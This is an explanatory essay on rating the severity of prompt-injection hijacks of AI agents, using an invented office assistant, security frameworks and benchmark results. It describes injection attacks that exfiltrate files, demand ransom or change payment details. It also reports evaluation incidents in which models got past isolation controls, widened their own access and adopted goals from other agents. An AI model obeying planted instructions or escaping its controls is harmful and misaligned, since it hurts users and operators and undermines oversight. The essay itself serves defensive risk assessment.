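# Should the severity of an exploit scale with the capability of the model it hijacks?

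## What is being rated when a model is hijacked

For about two decades, security teams have rated flaws in ordinary software by severity, meaning how much harm a flaw does when exploited. The rating helps vendors decide how quickly to write a fix and customers decide which fixes to install first. AI models complicate this practice because a hijacked model can carry out work for the attacker. Someone who exploits a flaw in a mail server gains access but must supply the skill to use it, while someone who takes over a model that searches files and sends mail can leave much of the job to the model. A more capable model might therefore do more damage when hijacked, and existing ways of rating flaws differ on whether the score should reflect that.

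### From model to agent

A large language model on its own can only take in text and produce more text. It becomes an agent when software around it turns some of that output into actions. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes an agent system as at least one generative model and "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools. The scaffolding typically gives the model a list of tools, such as a mail search or a file reader. The model writes a request to use one of them, the software runs the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished. CAISI notes that people can deploy such systems with little or no human oversight.

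The example from here on is an office assistant of this kind. It works for one employee of a company, reads that employee's incoming mail and the files colleagues share, and can send mail. The employee is its user, and the company that set it up is its operator. When the employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the scaffolding combines the operator's standing instructions, the employee's request, and the messages themselves into a single input. Anyone who knows the employee's address can write one of those messages.

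### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Attackers exploit that merging of texts. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes how they create an email, file or web page that looks like the material an agent normally handles, and put instructions for the agent inside. A model is hijacked if it acts on those instructions instead of those of its user or operator. In the office assistant's case, a message from a stranger might contain an instruction to send the employee's private files to an outside address. In January 2025, CAISI added a very similar task to its tests, in which the agent was to send all of a user's cloud files to an unknown recipient. CAISI frequently got the agent to follow such malicious instructions. The agent ran on a model from October 2024, so the success rates are out of date, but the attack still takes the same form.

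Developers have not fixed prompt injection the way they fixed SQL injection, a flaw that looks much the same. In SQL injection, text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never interprets the visitor's text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that the comparison misleads people. A database processes commands and data differently, while a language model does not separate them and only predicts the next token from all the text so far.

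Developers can still label the parts of the input, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) considers delimiters and role labels useful engineering practice, not a hard security boundary. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, offer an explanation of why labels fail. They measured how models internally represent who is speaking and found that these representations depend more on a passage's style than on its label, so a command on a web page can pass for the user's request if it reads like one. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, proved that no mechanism working only inside the processing path shared by instructions and data can guarantee perfect prevention, though their proof does not cover designs that enforce the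 separation outside that path. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists separating instructions from data as an open research problem and describes most current approaches as best-effort heuristics.

A rating serves a different purpose for a hijacking flaw than for an ordinary bug. A software vendor can usually patch an ordinary bug, but the developer of a hijacked model may block the reported attack without removing the underlying weakness, leaving the operator to manage the remaining risk. David C suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf.

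Attackers are already sending mail of this kind. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported in October on messages that the security company Barracuda had analysed. Each contained an ordinary phishing lure for the recipient and hidden instructions for the assistant that summarises the inbox. Barracuda also described an invoice email with instructions for the assistant to add a false priority item changing a supplier's payment details, so that an employee might wire money to the attacker. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

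### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

A prompt injection is text planted in material a model reads, such as a web page, an email or a file, that the model treats as instructions. Many writers call this "indirect" prompt injection. The attacker is a third party who turns someone else's agent against its user or operator. In a jailbreak, a model's own user prompts it in a way that gets past its safeguards against harmful requests. The user is the attacker, and the victims are usually outside the conversation, such as the owners of a computer network that the user attacks with the model's help.

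People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking. Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, complained in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* (2024) that people often wrote "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. The two are still mixed. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a 2026 newsletter article, points out that OWASP, which publishes widely used lists of software security risks, counts jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. An attacker can also combine them. Blue41's *Prompt injection 101*, an explainer from the Belgian university KU Leuven, treats jailbreaking as a goal and prompt injection as a method that can serve that goal or others, such as leaking confidential data. A severity rating is therefore hard to judge without knowing which meaning its author had in mind.

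The distinction matters for severity because hijacking the office assistant gives an attacker use of the employee's mailbox and files, while jailbreaking a chatbot gives someone who already had access to it help that it would otherwise have refused. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* made a similar distinction. It did not count a manipulated response as a vulnerability within its scheme if only the attacker saw it, and it assigned higher severity when the response reached other users or fed into decisions that affected them. Under that rule, the planted email is a security flaw, but a jailbreak whose output only the attacker sees falls outside the scheme, however dangerous the output. Microsoft still asked researchers to report such cases through other channels.

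### Severity, likelihood and risk

Severity is how much harm a flaw does when somebody exploits it, and likelihood is the probability that somebody will. NIST, the US standards agency, defines risk in its glossary as typically a function of the adverse impacts that would arise if an event occurs and the likelihood that it occurs. One common way to combine impact and likelihood is expected loss, which is the expected number of successful attacks in a year multiplied by the average loss from each.

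Some invented figures for the office assistant show why it helps to keep the terms apart.

| | Planted emails per year | Share that succeed | Loss per success | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 200 | 5% | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| Stronger model that resists better | 200 | 2.5% | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| Stronger model that resists better and does more damage once hijacked | 200 | 2.5% | $40,000 | $200,000 |

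In the bottom row, the expected loss is the same as with the weaker model, but each incident does twice as much damage. A team that tracked only expected loss would see no change and might be badly prepared for an incident. If it tracked only the share of attacks that succeed, it would conclude that the situation had improved.

CAISI's hijacking tests illustrate the difference between an attack's likelihood of success and the harm it does. Across five malicious tasks, the average success rate was 57% when the testers tried each attack once and 80% when they tried each 25 times. Repetition made an attack more likely to succeed but did not change the harm of any single success. The tasks themselves differed widely in harm. One was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and another was to send out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom. CAISI concluded that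 a low success rate for data theft is no reason to dismiss the scenario, because the consequences are so much worse.

### CVSS and the idea of a flaw in a product

The standard numerical measure of severity is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by FIRST, a US non-profit. It scores each flaw from 0 to 10. In the current version, scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high and scores of 9.0 or above are critical. The *Vulnerability Metrics* page of the US government's National Vulnerability Database states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk." FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) also warns against using the base score, the part that vendors normally publish, as the only gauge of risk.

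FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) bases the base score on characteristics of a product's flaw that stay constant over time and wherever people run the product, and it assumes a reasonable worst case for the harm. The vendor usually knows the flaw best but knows little about each customer's network, so it publishes one base score for everybody. Customers rely on the vendor for information about the flaw, but they know their own networks and can adjust the score for their circumstances and for signs that attackers are using the flaw. CVSS does not measure the number of customers affected or the money lost in a breach.

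This arrangement works for a mail server because every customer with the same version runs the same code. An agent's operator, however, may be able to swap the model by changing one setting, while the mail connection, the file access and the rest of the software stay the same. It is unclear whether the model then belongs to the flaw's constant characteristics or to the circumstances that each customer adjusts for. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) covers what industry and researchers told CAISI about agent security. It reports widespread agreement that the fundamental principles of cybersecurity remain relevant to agents but will require adaptation.

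### Four things people call power

Warnings about "more powerful" AI systems can refer to any of four properties, and a rater needs to know which one has changed.

*Capability* is how well a model can carry out tasks, whoever sets them. A more capable office assistant is better at finding the one relevant contract among ten thousand files, whether for its user or for an attacker whose instructions it follows.

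*Autonomy* is how much the agent does before a person checks its work. An assistant that drafts replies for approval has less autonomy than one that sends them without review.

*Permissions* are the data, tools and accounts the agent has been given access to. If the operator connects the assistant to the finance department's drive, a hijacker can reach that drive through it, even though the model is no more capable than before.

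*Resistance to attack* is how reliably the model ignores planted instructions. It mainly affects how likely an attack is to succeed, whereas the other three mainly affect how much harm a successful attack does.

Each of these can change without the others. CAISI largely separates them in its request for information, which lists measures that make a model more robust to prompt injection, restrictions on data and tools, and human approval of consequential actions as different kinds of control. It also lists model capability and tool use separately among the factors that might affect threats. The four are easy to confuse because they tend to change together. A new model may be both more capable and more resistant than the old one, and an operator pleased with it may give it more access and check it less often. If a serious incident follows, the new model will look like the cause, although the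 wider access may have caused most of the damage.

### The same flaw with a stronger model

To isolate capability, suppose the office assistant's operator replaces its model with a stronger one and changes nothing else, so the assistant keeps the same mailbox, shared files and freedom to send mail without approval. Before the change, a researcher showed that a planted instruction could make the assistant send private files to an outsider, and the operator rated the flaw's severity. The researcher now shows that the same kind of instruction works on the new model. Should the rating change?

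One answer is no, because the harm depends on the agent's permissions. David C rates the impact of a prompt injection by the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools, regardless of the model's skill. Another answer is yes, because a more capable model may pick out more damaging files and complete tasks that a weaker one would have failed to finish. A third answer is that capability should count only to the extent that it gives attackers something they could not get from existing tools. According to Resilient Cyber, the AI developer Anthropic proposed this criterion for jailbreaks in June 2026 and called it "capability gain".

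## Choosing what the score should measure

When the office assistant's operator installs a stronger model, planted emails may succeed less often but do more harm when they succeed. Whether the severity rating should change depends on which of these effects it should measure, and a short formula can separate the two.

### Expected loss per attempt

The expected loss from one attack attempt is the product of three quantities:

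expected loss per attempt = follow rate × completion rate × loss when the task is finished

The follow rate is the share of attack attempts in which the model starts to act on the attacker's instructions. The completion rate is the share of those attempts in which the model finishes the attacker's task. Their product is the attack success rate, which counts toward likelihood. The loss is the average harm a finished task does to the victim, and it counts toward severity.

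The formula treats an unfinished task as harmless, although an assistant that deletes files and then fails to send the ransom note has already done damage. It also covers only one attempt, so a yearly figure requires an estimate of how many emails attackers will plant.

Banks calculate expected losses on loans in much the same way, multiplying the probability that a borrower defaults, the share of the money they lose in a default, and the amount outstanding at the time. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) adapt this calculation to AI agents by multiplying the probability of a harmful action, the severity of the harm, and the agent's blast radius. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines blast radius as the resources and effects that one mistake or compromise can reach before a new authorisation decision is required. The formula above includes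 this reach in the loss. Making it a separate factor is useful because an operator can reduce it by withdrawing permissions, whichever model the agent runs on. Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the US Federal Reserve, call their numbers illustrative and leave calibration against real deployments as an open problem.

### How capability moves each factor

Greater capability can raise or lower the follow rate. A stronger model may be better at recognising an attack, but it is also better at understanding and carrying out whatever instructions it reads. *ToolHazard* (2026) reports both effects. Newer model generations were somewhat safer than their predecessors, but one small model was less affected because it followed instructions poorly. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) found that a model's family and training mattered more than its capability in a large public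 hacking competition.

The completion rate usually rises with capability. *When the Manual Lies* (2026), a study of malicious instructions hidden in the descriptions of an agent's tools, reports that weaker models sometimes "failed safely" because they could not follow the attacker's multi-step instructions. The effect is smaller when the attacker's task is easy. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) attacked an agent running on a small model with about seven billion parameters, and the agent sent sensitive data to the attacker in about 89% of 480 runs. The data was already in the model's input, so the theft took little skill, and a frontier model could hardly improve on that rate.

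A stronger model increases the loss per finished task only if it finds something worse to do. Two thefts from the same mailbox can cause very different losses, depending on whether the model picks out old newsletters or an unsigned acquisition contract. If the mailbox holds only newsletters, a stronger model doesn't increase the loss.

### A worked example

The following figures for the office assistant are invented.

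| | Follow rate | Completion rate | Attack success rate | Loss per finished task | Expected loss per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 20% | 30% | 6% | $50,000 | $3,000 |
| Stronger model | 5% | 90% | 4.5% | $200,000 | $9,000 |
| Stronger model, with permissions that cap the loss at $50,000 | 5% | 90% | 4.5% | $50,000 | $2,250 |

The stronger model follows planted instructions a quarter as often as the weaker one. Its attack success rate is only slightly lower, because it finishes most of what it starts, and its expected loss is three times as high, because it finds more valuable files. If the operator limits the assistant to files whose theft could cost no more than $50,000, the weaker model's expected loss stays at $3,000, since its thefts never cost more than $50,000 anyway. The stronger model's expected loss falls from $9,000 to $2,250, so upgrading to it now makes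 the company safer.

With these rates, the two models are equally dangerous when a theft by the stronger one costs about $66,700, a third more than a theft by the weaker one. So the answer depends on whether a stronger model can do more harm with the same permissions. If it can, a rating that ignores capability will miss the increase in harm; otherwise, raising the score for a stronger model would penalise an improvement.

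The size of the loss matters even more when an attacker keeps trying. Suppose someone sends 100 planted emails, each succeeds or fails independently, and stealing the same files twice adds no further loss. The chance of at least one success is then 99.8% with the weaker model and 99.0% with the stronger one. Better resistance barely helps against this attacker unless somebody notices the early failures and blocks the sender. The main difference left is the loss, which is $50,000 with the weaker model and $200,000 with the stronger one.

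### The case for rating permissions alone

Many security specialists would leave the model's capability out of the score. They assume that attackers will eventually fool the model, so they focus on limiting what it can reach. In one article, David C recommends deterministic safeguards, which are ordinary software rules that constrain the agent's actions whatever text the model produces. David C also cites a rule of thumb from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the material it is processing. While reading a stranger's email, the office assistant would have no more access than the stranger.

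*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) defines the danger without reference to any particular model. An agent is vulnerable to data theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated such attacks, and notes that vendors usually fixed them by closing the route through which the stolen data could leave, which limited what a fooled model could do.

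Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned a similar list into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should run only under supervision, such as human approval of its actions. Meta states that under this rule "the severity of security risks is deterministically reduced", so the reduction does not depend on the model behaving well. The office assistant has all three. Its operator could comply by letting it read mail only from trusted senders, removing its access to private files, or requiring the employee's approval for messages to anyone but trusted recipients.

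OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) gives similar advice. It compares an agent to a customer service worker who can grant refunds. Some customers will lie to the worker, so the company's software limits how much the worker can refund, which protects the company equally well whether the worker is gullible or brilliant.

An assistant's permissions set an upper bound on the harm an exploit can do, because no model can do more through the assistant's tools than a perfectly skilled attacker with the same tools. A score set at that bound never understates the harm, and the operator can calculate it without testing a model. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorisation in agents, describes one way to do this, which is to draw a graph of who may access what and count every resource the agent can reach in it.

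Such a score is also stable, because it changes only when somebody changes the permissions. The office assistant's operator may change models several times a year, and the model's developer may update it in between. If the score depended on capability, each change would require new tests, and two customers running the same product on different models would see different scores for the same flaw. Nagaraj and Lee reach a related conclusion using a mathematical model in which attackers and defenders both improve over time. They find that removing a dangerous action an agent can take protects against attackers however skilled they become, whereas detection has to improve each time the attackers do.

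Some evidence supports the emphasis on authority. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) recreated security incidents and ran five models through them. All five caused harm more often through unchecked authority than through untrusted instructions such as prompt injections. GPT-5.6-luna, for example, caused harm 32% of the time with unchecked authority and 7% with untrusted instructions. The models caused no harm when there was a confirmation step or tracking of where data flowed. These results measure how often harm occurred, not how large it was, and the unchecked-authority cases involved no attacker. Still, they suggest that external limits can work when a model's own judgment fails.

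However, limits have to cover every route. Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026), in *MATRA*, assessed a personal agent that a software developer used to answer customer email. In their scenario, a malicious customer plants instructions in a support message to steal other customers' records, a risk they rated at 9, or very high. Blocking network access from the container where the agent ran its commands left the rating at 9, because the agent could still send data out in other ways. The rating fell to 3, or moderate, only after they restricted who could receive the agent's mail and what its messages could contain. They judged the planted instructions just as likely to work in all three cases.

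Scores rated at the upper bound are safe to rely on, but they can be of little help in deciding which agent to fix first. An operator with fifty agents that can all read and send mail would give them all the same score, even if half ran on models too weak to complete a theft.

### Extra harm within the same permissions

People who think the score should count capability can accept that a model's permissions limit the damage an exploit can do. They argue that real attacks usually fall well short of that limit, and that a more capable model brings them closer to it. A model with permission to read ten thousand files or to send mail can do many different things, most of them harmless. The damage a hijacker can do therefore depends on how well the model chooses among them.

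Finding valuable data is the simplest case. An attacker who plants an email does not know what the employee's files contain, and can only ask for something like "the most sensitive documents". A weak model might match keywords and return a training handout marked "confidential", while a strong one could read the files, work out that the company is about to be sold, and collect the documents that reveal the price. It could also do this much faster than a human intruder, who might need days to read ten thousand files and would risk discovery throughout. "The worst an attacker could do with direct access" therefore depends on how skilled and fast the rater imagines the attacker to be.

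A capable model can also chain individually harmless steps. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives an example that involves no attacker. An agent that processes invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so it can keep working. The supplier and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but nobody authorised it to commit the company to a contract. An attacker could deliberately look for such combinations, and a model that plans well would find more of them. The guide suggests assessing an agent by its "maximum completed effect", the most consequential outcome it can produce before another independent decision is required. That outcome depends on the agent's skill as well as its access.

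Persuasion is harder to contain, because people have permissions that the agent lacks. If the operator follows Meta's rule and lets the office assistant write only to colleagues, a hijacked assistant can no longer send the files out, but it can still ask someone in finance to change a supplier's bank details. A clumsy request would probably raise suspicion, but one written in the employee's usual style and citing a real invoice from the mailbox might not. The assistant has permission to send mail in both cases, so the difference in harm comes from the quality of the message. Agents can also persuade each other. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, a compromised agent can persuade other agents as well as attack them technically, and dividing up the network no longer contains the spread once persuasion alone can sustain it.

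An agent cannot complete long tasks without planning. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), a study of coding agents that act on physical equipment, argues that a more capable agent is more likely to carry a harmful task to completion. Gains in capability therefore increase risk unless the agent's safety awareness improves at the same pace.

There is better evidence that capability raises the completion rate than that it raises the loss. Testers usually choose the attacker's task in advance, such as sending a particular file to a particular address, and a fixed task does roughly the same harm whichever model finishes it. To measure the loss, they would have to give the hijacked model an open-ended goal and put a value on what it obtained. Until such tests are common, a rater has to judge from the model's permissions how much a more skilled model could increase the loss. The increase would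 be very small if the model can only issue refunds of up to $50 to existing customers, but could be large if it has unrestricted email, a web browser, or the ability to run code.

### When the limits themselves fail

A cap on harm depends on the controls that enforce it, and in 2026 several agents went beyond the limits their developers had intended. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how models in cybersecurity evaluations in July got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three other organisations, and Anthropic later reported a fourth incident.

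No attacker had hijacked these agents. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) observed that the incidents at both companies suggested that the models were focused on completing their evaluations rather than on pursuing independent goals, although OpenAI found that some of its agents had adopted goals from one another. The incidents are therefore evidence about whether limits hold, but not about how easily an outsider could take over an agent.

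The cases at Anthropic do little to weaken the permissions argument. The developers had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. The models' real permissions were therefore wider than the documented ones from the start, and a rater who checked the connection would have set a higher upper bound. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning a failure in the models' own conduct. Its later assessment also found biased reasoning and recklessness in the models.

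OpenAI's case weakens the argument more, because the models widened their own access. A less capable model would probably have stayed inside the same environment. When an agent can defeat the controls around it, the upper bound depends on the agent's capability, and a score calculated from the intended permissions will be too low.

Anthropic's incidents also cast doubt on Meta's claim that a prompt injection will have no meaningful impact if the agent has no access to sensitive data or systems. Anthropic concluded from them that advanced agents can be a substantial threat even in an environment that contains nothing sensitive.

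All of these evaluations asked models to break into systems, and the models ran without the full safeguards of released products. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to conduct a cyberattack, but a hijacker could give that instruction. How much this matters depends on what the agent can do. An office assistant that can only read and send mail has far fewer ways to attack the controls around it than one that can run code on the company's network. For an agent that can run code, a rater should test what it can actually reach and consider whether a strong model could reach more.

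### Capability as part of likelihood

Some raters may prefer to count a model's capability toward the likelihood of a successful attack, not its severity. A stolen customer list does the company the same harm whether a brilliant model or a mediocre one stole it, but the more skilled model is more likely to succeed. On this view, severity describes what the company could lose and rarely changes, while the likelihood estimate can change with every new model. When the overall risk rises, readers can then tell whether the potential loss grew or a successful attack became more likely.

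Van hamme and colleagues' method comes close to this. They ask the system's owner how badly the business would suffer if someone read, altered or blocked access to each asset, and rate the impact as low, moderate or high. They consider skill only when estimating likelihood, by comparing the attacker's technical ability with what the attack requires. In the case of the stolen customer records, the impact stayed high, and the added restrictions lowered the risk by making a leak less likely.

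In their method, skill means the human attacker's skill, not the model's. A hijacked model complicates the comparison because it supplies skill that the attacker lacks. The malicious customer in their example has little technical ability and only needs to write a convincing message. One could extend the method by lowering the skill it assumes an attack requires as the model improves, so that the model's capability would affect likelihood as well.

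But a stronger model may also cause a larger loss when it succeeds. In the worked example, a rater who fixed the loss at $50,000 for both models would calculate $3,000 for the weaker model and $2,250 for the stronger one, and so miss that the stronger model's thefts cost four times as much. Fixing the loss at the worst case of $200,000 would give $12,000 for the weaker model and $9,000 for the stronger one, making the weaker model look more dangerous even though it never finds the files that would make a theft so costly.

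Splitting the attack into more specific outcomes solves this. Suppose the rater lists theft of ordinary files, which costs $50,000, and theft of the acquisition documents, which costs $200,000. The weaker model steals the ordinary files in 30% of the attempts it follows and never gets the acquisition documents. The stronger model targets the acquisition documents and steals them in 90% of the attempts it follows. The expected losses are again $3,000 and $9,000, but each outcome now has the same severity for both models, and the effects of capability appear only in the completion rates.

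Whether capability counts as severity or likelihood therefore depends partly on how specifically the rater describes the harm. "The assistant leaks private files" covers a wide range of losses, so a better model will shift the average, whereas the loss from "The assistant leaks the acquisition documents" is fairly stable. Van hamme and colleagues use the more specific kind of description, identifying an asset and a concrete harm in each scenario.

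The finer approach takes more work, and the rater has to think of the outcomes in advance. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that an analyst's knowledge limits how complete their attack trees can be. The outcomes most likely to be missing are the ones that a capability increase makes newly possible. A vendor that publishes one score for a flaw also has to decide which outcome the score describes. If it chooses the theft of the acquisition documents, the score will overstate the present danger to customers with weak models, but it will be right once they upgrade.

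## Testing whether stronger models are easier to hijack

In the worked example, which used invented figures, the stronger model followed planted instructions a quarter as often as the weaker one. Results from real tests conflict on whether stronger models resist better, partly because testers use the term "attack success rate" for different measurements.

### What a success rate depends on

Some testers replay a fixed list of planted texts, while others use an adaptive attacker, a person or program that revises each text after seeing how the model responded. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) compared the two methods on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated agent tasks. A single fixed text hijacked Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model, in 10.4% of scenarios, while the best adaptive attacker succeeded in 84.1%. For Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, tested on a smaller sample of scenarios,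 the rate rose only from 4.1% to 6.2%, even with hundreds of attempts per scenario. Qwen's measured hijack rate was therefore about two and a half times Haiku's with the fixed text, but more than 13 times Haiku's with adaptive attackers.

A fixed list of attacks can also make a strong model look almost invulnerable if the attacks were collected from weak models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* took successful attacks from a large public competition and reran them on other models. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on every other model, but none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus 4.5.

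Testers also calculate success rates differently. Some report the share of attempts that succeed, while others report the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. In the competition, attackers succeeded in 0.5% of their attempts on Opus 4.5 but in 13 of its 37 scenarios, or 35%. A rater who compared one model's 0.5% with another model's 35% could be comparing two equally resistant models.

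The test also needs a way to judge whether an attack succeeded. A program can check whether a file left the machine, but it misses cases where the agent started to comply and then stopped. A language model can catch these by reading the whole record, though it makes mistakes. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used both methods and had people check a sample. Its main judge, the small model GPT-4o-mini, missed 24 of the 60 runs in which people saw the agent comply. A majority vote of three models agreed with people much more closely.

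Small samples add uncertainty. Rashidi (2026), in *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts*, recorded no successes in 336 attempts to make Claude Haiku 4.5 abandon its task, but the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true success rates that fit the result, still reached about 1%. Such an interval accounts only for chance variation in the sample, not for better attacks that the tester never tried, and it is too narrow if many of the attempts were near copies of each other.

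Many studies report only the attack success rate, which combines the follow rate with the completion rate. A stronger model may have a higher success rate because it follows the attacker's instructions more often, or only because it is better at carrying them out. Researchers can distinguish these explanations only by measuring completion separately.

### Comparisons across model families

The competition is the largest of these tests, and its results came out in March 2026. The security company Gray Swan ran it with several AI developers and the UK and US government AI institutes. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The models worked as agents that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer, and the attacker controlled one piece of the material they read. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent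 took the harmful action and hid this from the user in its final reply.

Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers compared these rates with the models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, and found a correlation of −0.31. More capable models tended to be slightly harder to hijack, but the p-value was 0.3, meaning that a correlation at least this strong would appear about three times in ten if there were no relationship. With only 13 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.74 to +0.29, so the data are consistent with anything from a strong tendency for more capable models to resist better to a mild tendency for them to resist worse.

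The correlation is weak because models with similar capability can differ in how well they resist attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, both scored around 85% on GPQA Diamond, but attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Within Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family, the more capable models did resist better, with attackers succeeding 1.3% of the time against Haiku, 1.0% against Sonnet and 0.5% against Opus. Contrasts like these led the organisers to conclude that family and training matter more than capability.

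These rates are not estimates of how often real attacks succeed, because participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. A stranger writing to the office assistant would have neither advantage. The comparison with capability scores is also rough, since participants chose which models to attack and the organisers switched off extended reasoning for most models. Success rates also varied with the kind of work. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 16.2% of attempts when it was operating a computer, nearly double the rate when it was using tools.

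Nguyen and colleagues reached a similar result with longer tasks. They gave 19 models 40 jobs, such as fixing bugs and setting up software, and planted 56 kinds of malicious instruction in files and other material the agents would meet along the way. Across 26,220 runs without added defences, the average success rate was 19.6%. Three OpenAI models show how little their capability predicted:

| | Success rate, model judge | Success rate, automatic check | User's task completed under attack |
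|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Nano | 8.4% | 5.6% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 25.8% | 94.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 19.6% | 87.8% |

Attackers hijacked GPT-5 about three times as often as GPT-5-Nano, a far less capable model. GPT-5 often carried out the planted instructions alongside the user's request, as if they were a legitimate part of the job. Because it still finished the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, a user might notice nothing wrong. Attackers hijacked the newer GPT-5.4 less often than GPT-5, but still more often than GPT-5-Nano.

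Across the models that Nguyen and colleagues plotted, the correlation between attack success rate and score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, was −0.28. That is almost the same as in the competition, but they left out GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, two of the most informative cases. Models that took more steps on ordinary tasks tended to have higher attack success rates, with a correlation of about 0.50. Exposure to more planted text over a longer run may not explain this, because within any one model, longer runs were no more likely to be hijacked.

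Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded only 3.2% of the time in the benchmark, but Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading this as resistance, because a spending limit had cut the model's runs short. An agent that stops early has less time to follow an attacker's instructions.

The software around the model also changed the results. When Nguyen and colleagues replayed successful attacks in two commercial coding agents, with the same models and tasks, only 22.4% worked again. Some would probably have failed on a second try in the original software too, since a model's output can vary between runs. Even so, the attack success rate in one product is a poor guide to the rate in another that runs on the same model.

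Other comparisons point the same way. Rashidi hijacked GPT-3.5 Turbo in 97% of attempts, the later GPT-4o mini in 68%, and the still newer GPT-4.1 mini in 96%. *AgentPerturb* (2026), which measured how much agents' scores fall when something disturbs their work, found that more capable models held up somewhat better. However, two DeepSeek models one point apart on a capability index differed more than tenfold in how far their scores fell on one benchmark. The study tested robustness in general, so it is only indirect evidence about hijacking.

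### The effect of training

To test what makes a model resist hijacking, researchers can start from one model and change only its training. Nguyen and colleagues did this with Meta-SecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama models trained to ignore planted instructions. Comparing different models cannot show why one resists better, because they differ in size, data and training all at once.

| | Before the training | After the training |
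|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 25.8% | 11.5% |
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 29.6% | 7.8% |

Training against injection changed the attack success rate much more than model size did. Before this training, the larger model was slightly easier to hijack, although the difference could be chance. Afterwards, the larger model was harder to hijack. A developer that trains its biggest model hardest against injection would produce the pattern in the Claude family, while one that neglects this training could produce the opposite.

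However, these figures come from a fixed set of attacks. Damianakis and Psounis point out that adaptive attackers have since broken Meta-SecAlign.

### Where larger models did worse

Models show inverse scaling when they get worse at something as they grow. For example, Wang and colleagues found in *DecodingTrust* (2023) that larger and more advanced language models were less secure.

Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2025), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors*, saw the same trend in groups of cooperating agents. They built five simulated workplaces, including a travel planner and a personal assistant, and secretly instructed one agent to talk the others into harmful actions. The attack's success rate rose from 67.6% with the 8-billion-parameter Llama to 81.7% with the 70-billion-parameter version, and from 62.4% with GPT-4o mini to 75.5%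 with GPT-4.1. Models that did better work in these simulations were generally easier to manipulate. The exception was Qwen3, a reasoning model, which had the lowest overall rate at 40.1%, although it did worst in the travel planner.

This design has an important weakness as a test of capability because the attacking agent ran on the same model as its victims, so a stronger model also faced a more persuasive attacker. Nöther and colleagues avoided that problem in another test by planting fixed text in the results of the agents' tools, which is also closer to the planted email. These attacks succeeded 27.5% of the time against the smaller Llama and 30.9% against the larger, a gap of about 3 points, compared with 14 when an agent did the attacking. The gap varied widely between workplaces. Attacks succeeded more often against the larger model when it worked as a personal assistant (46.0% versus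 20.6%), but less often when it wrote code (10.0% versus 23.1%).

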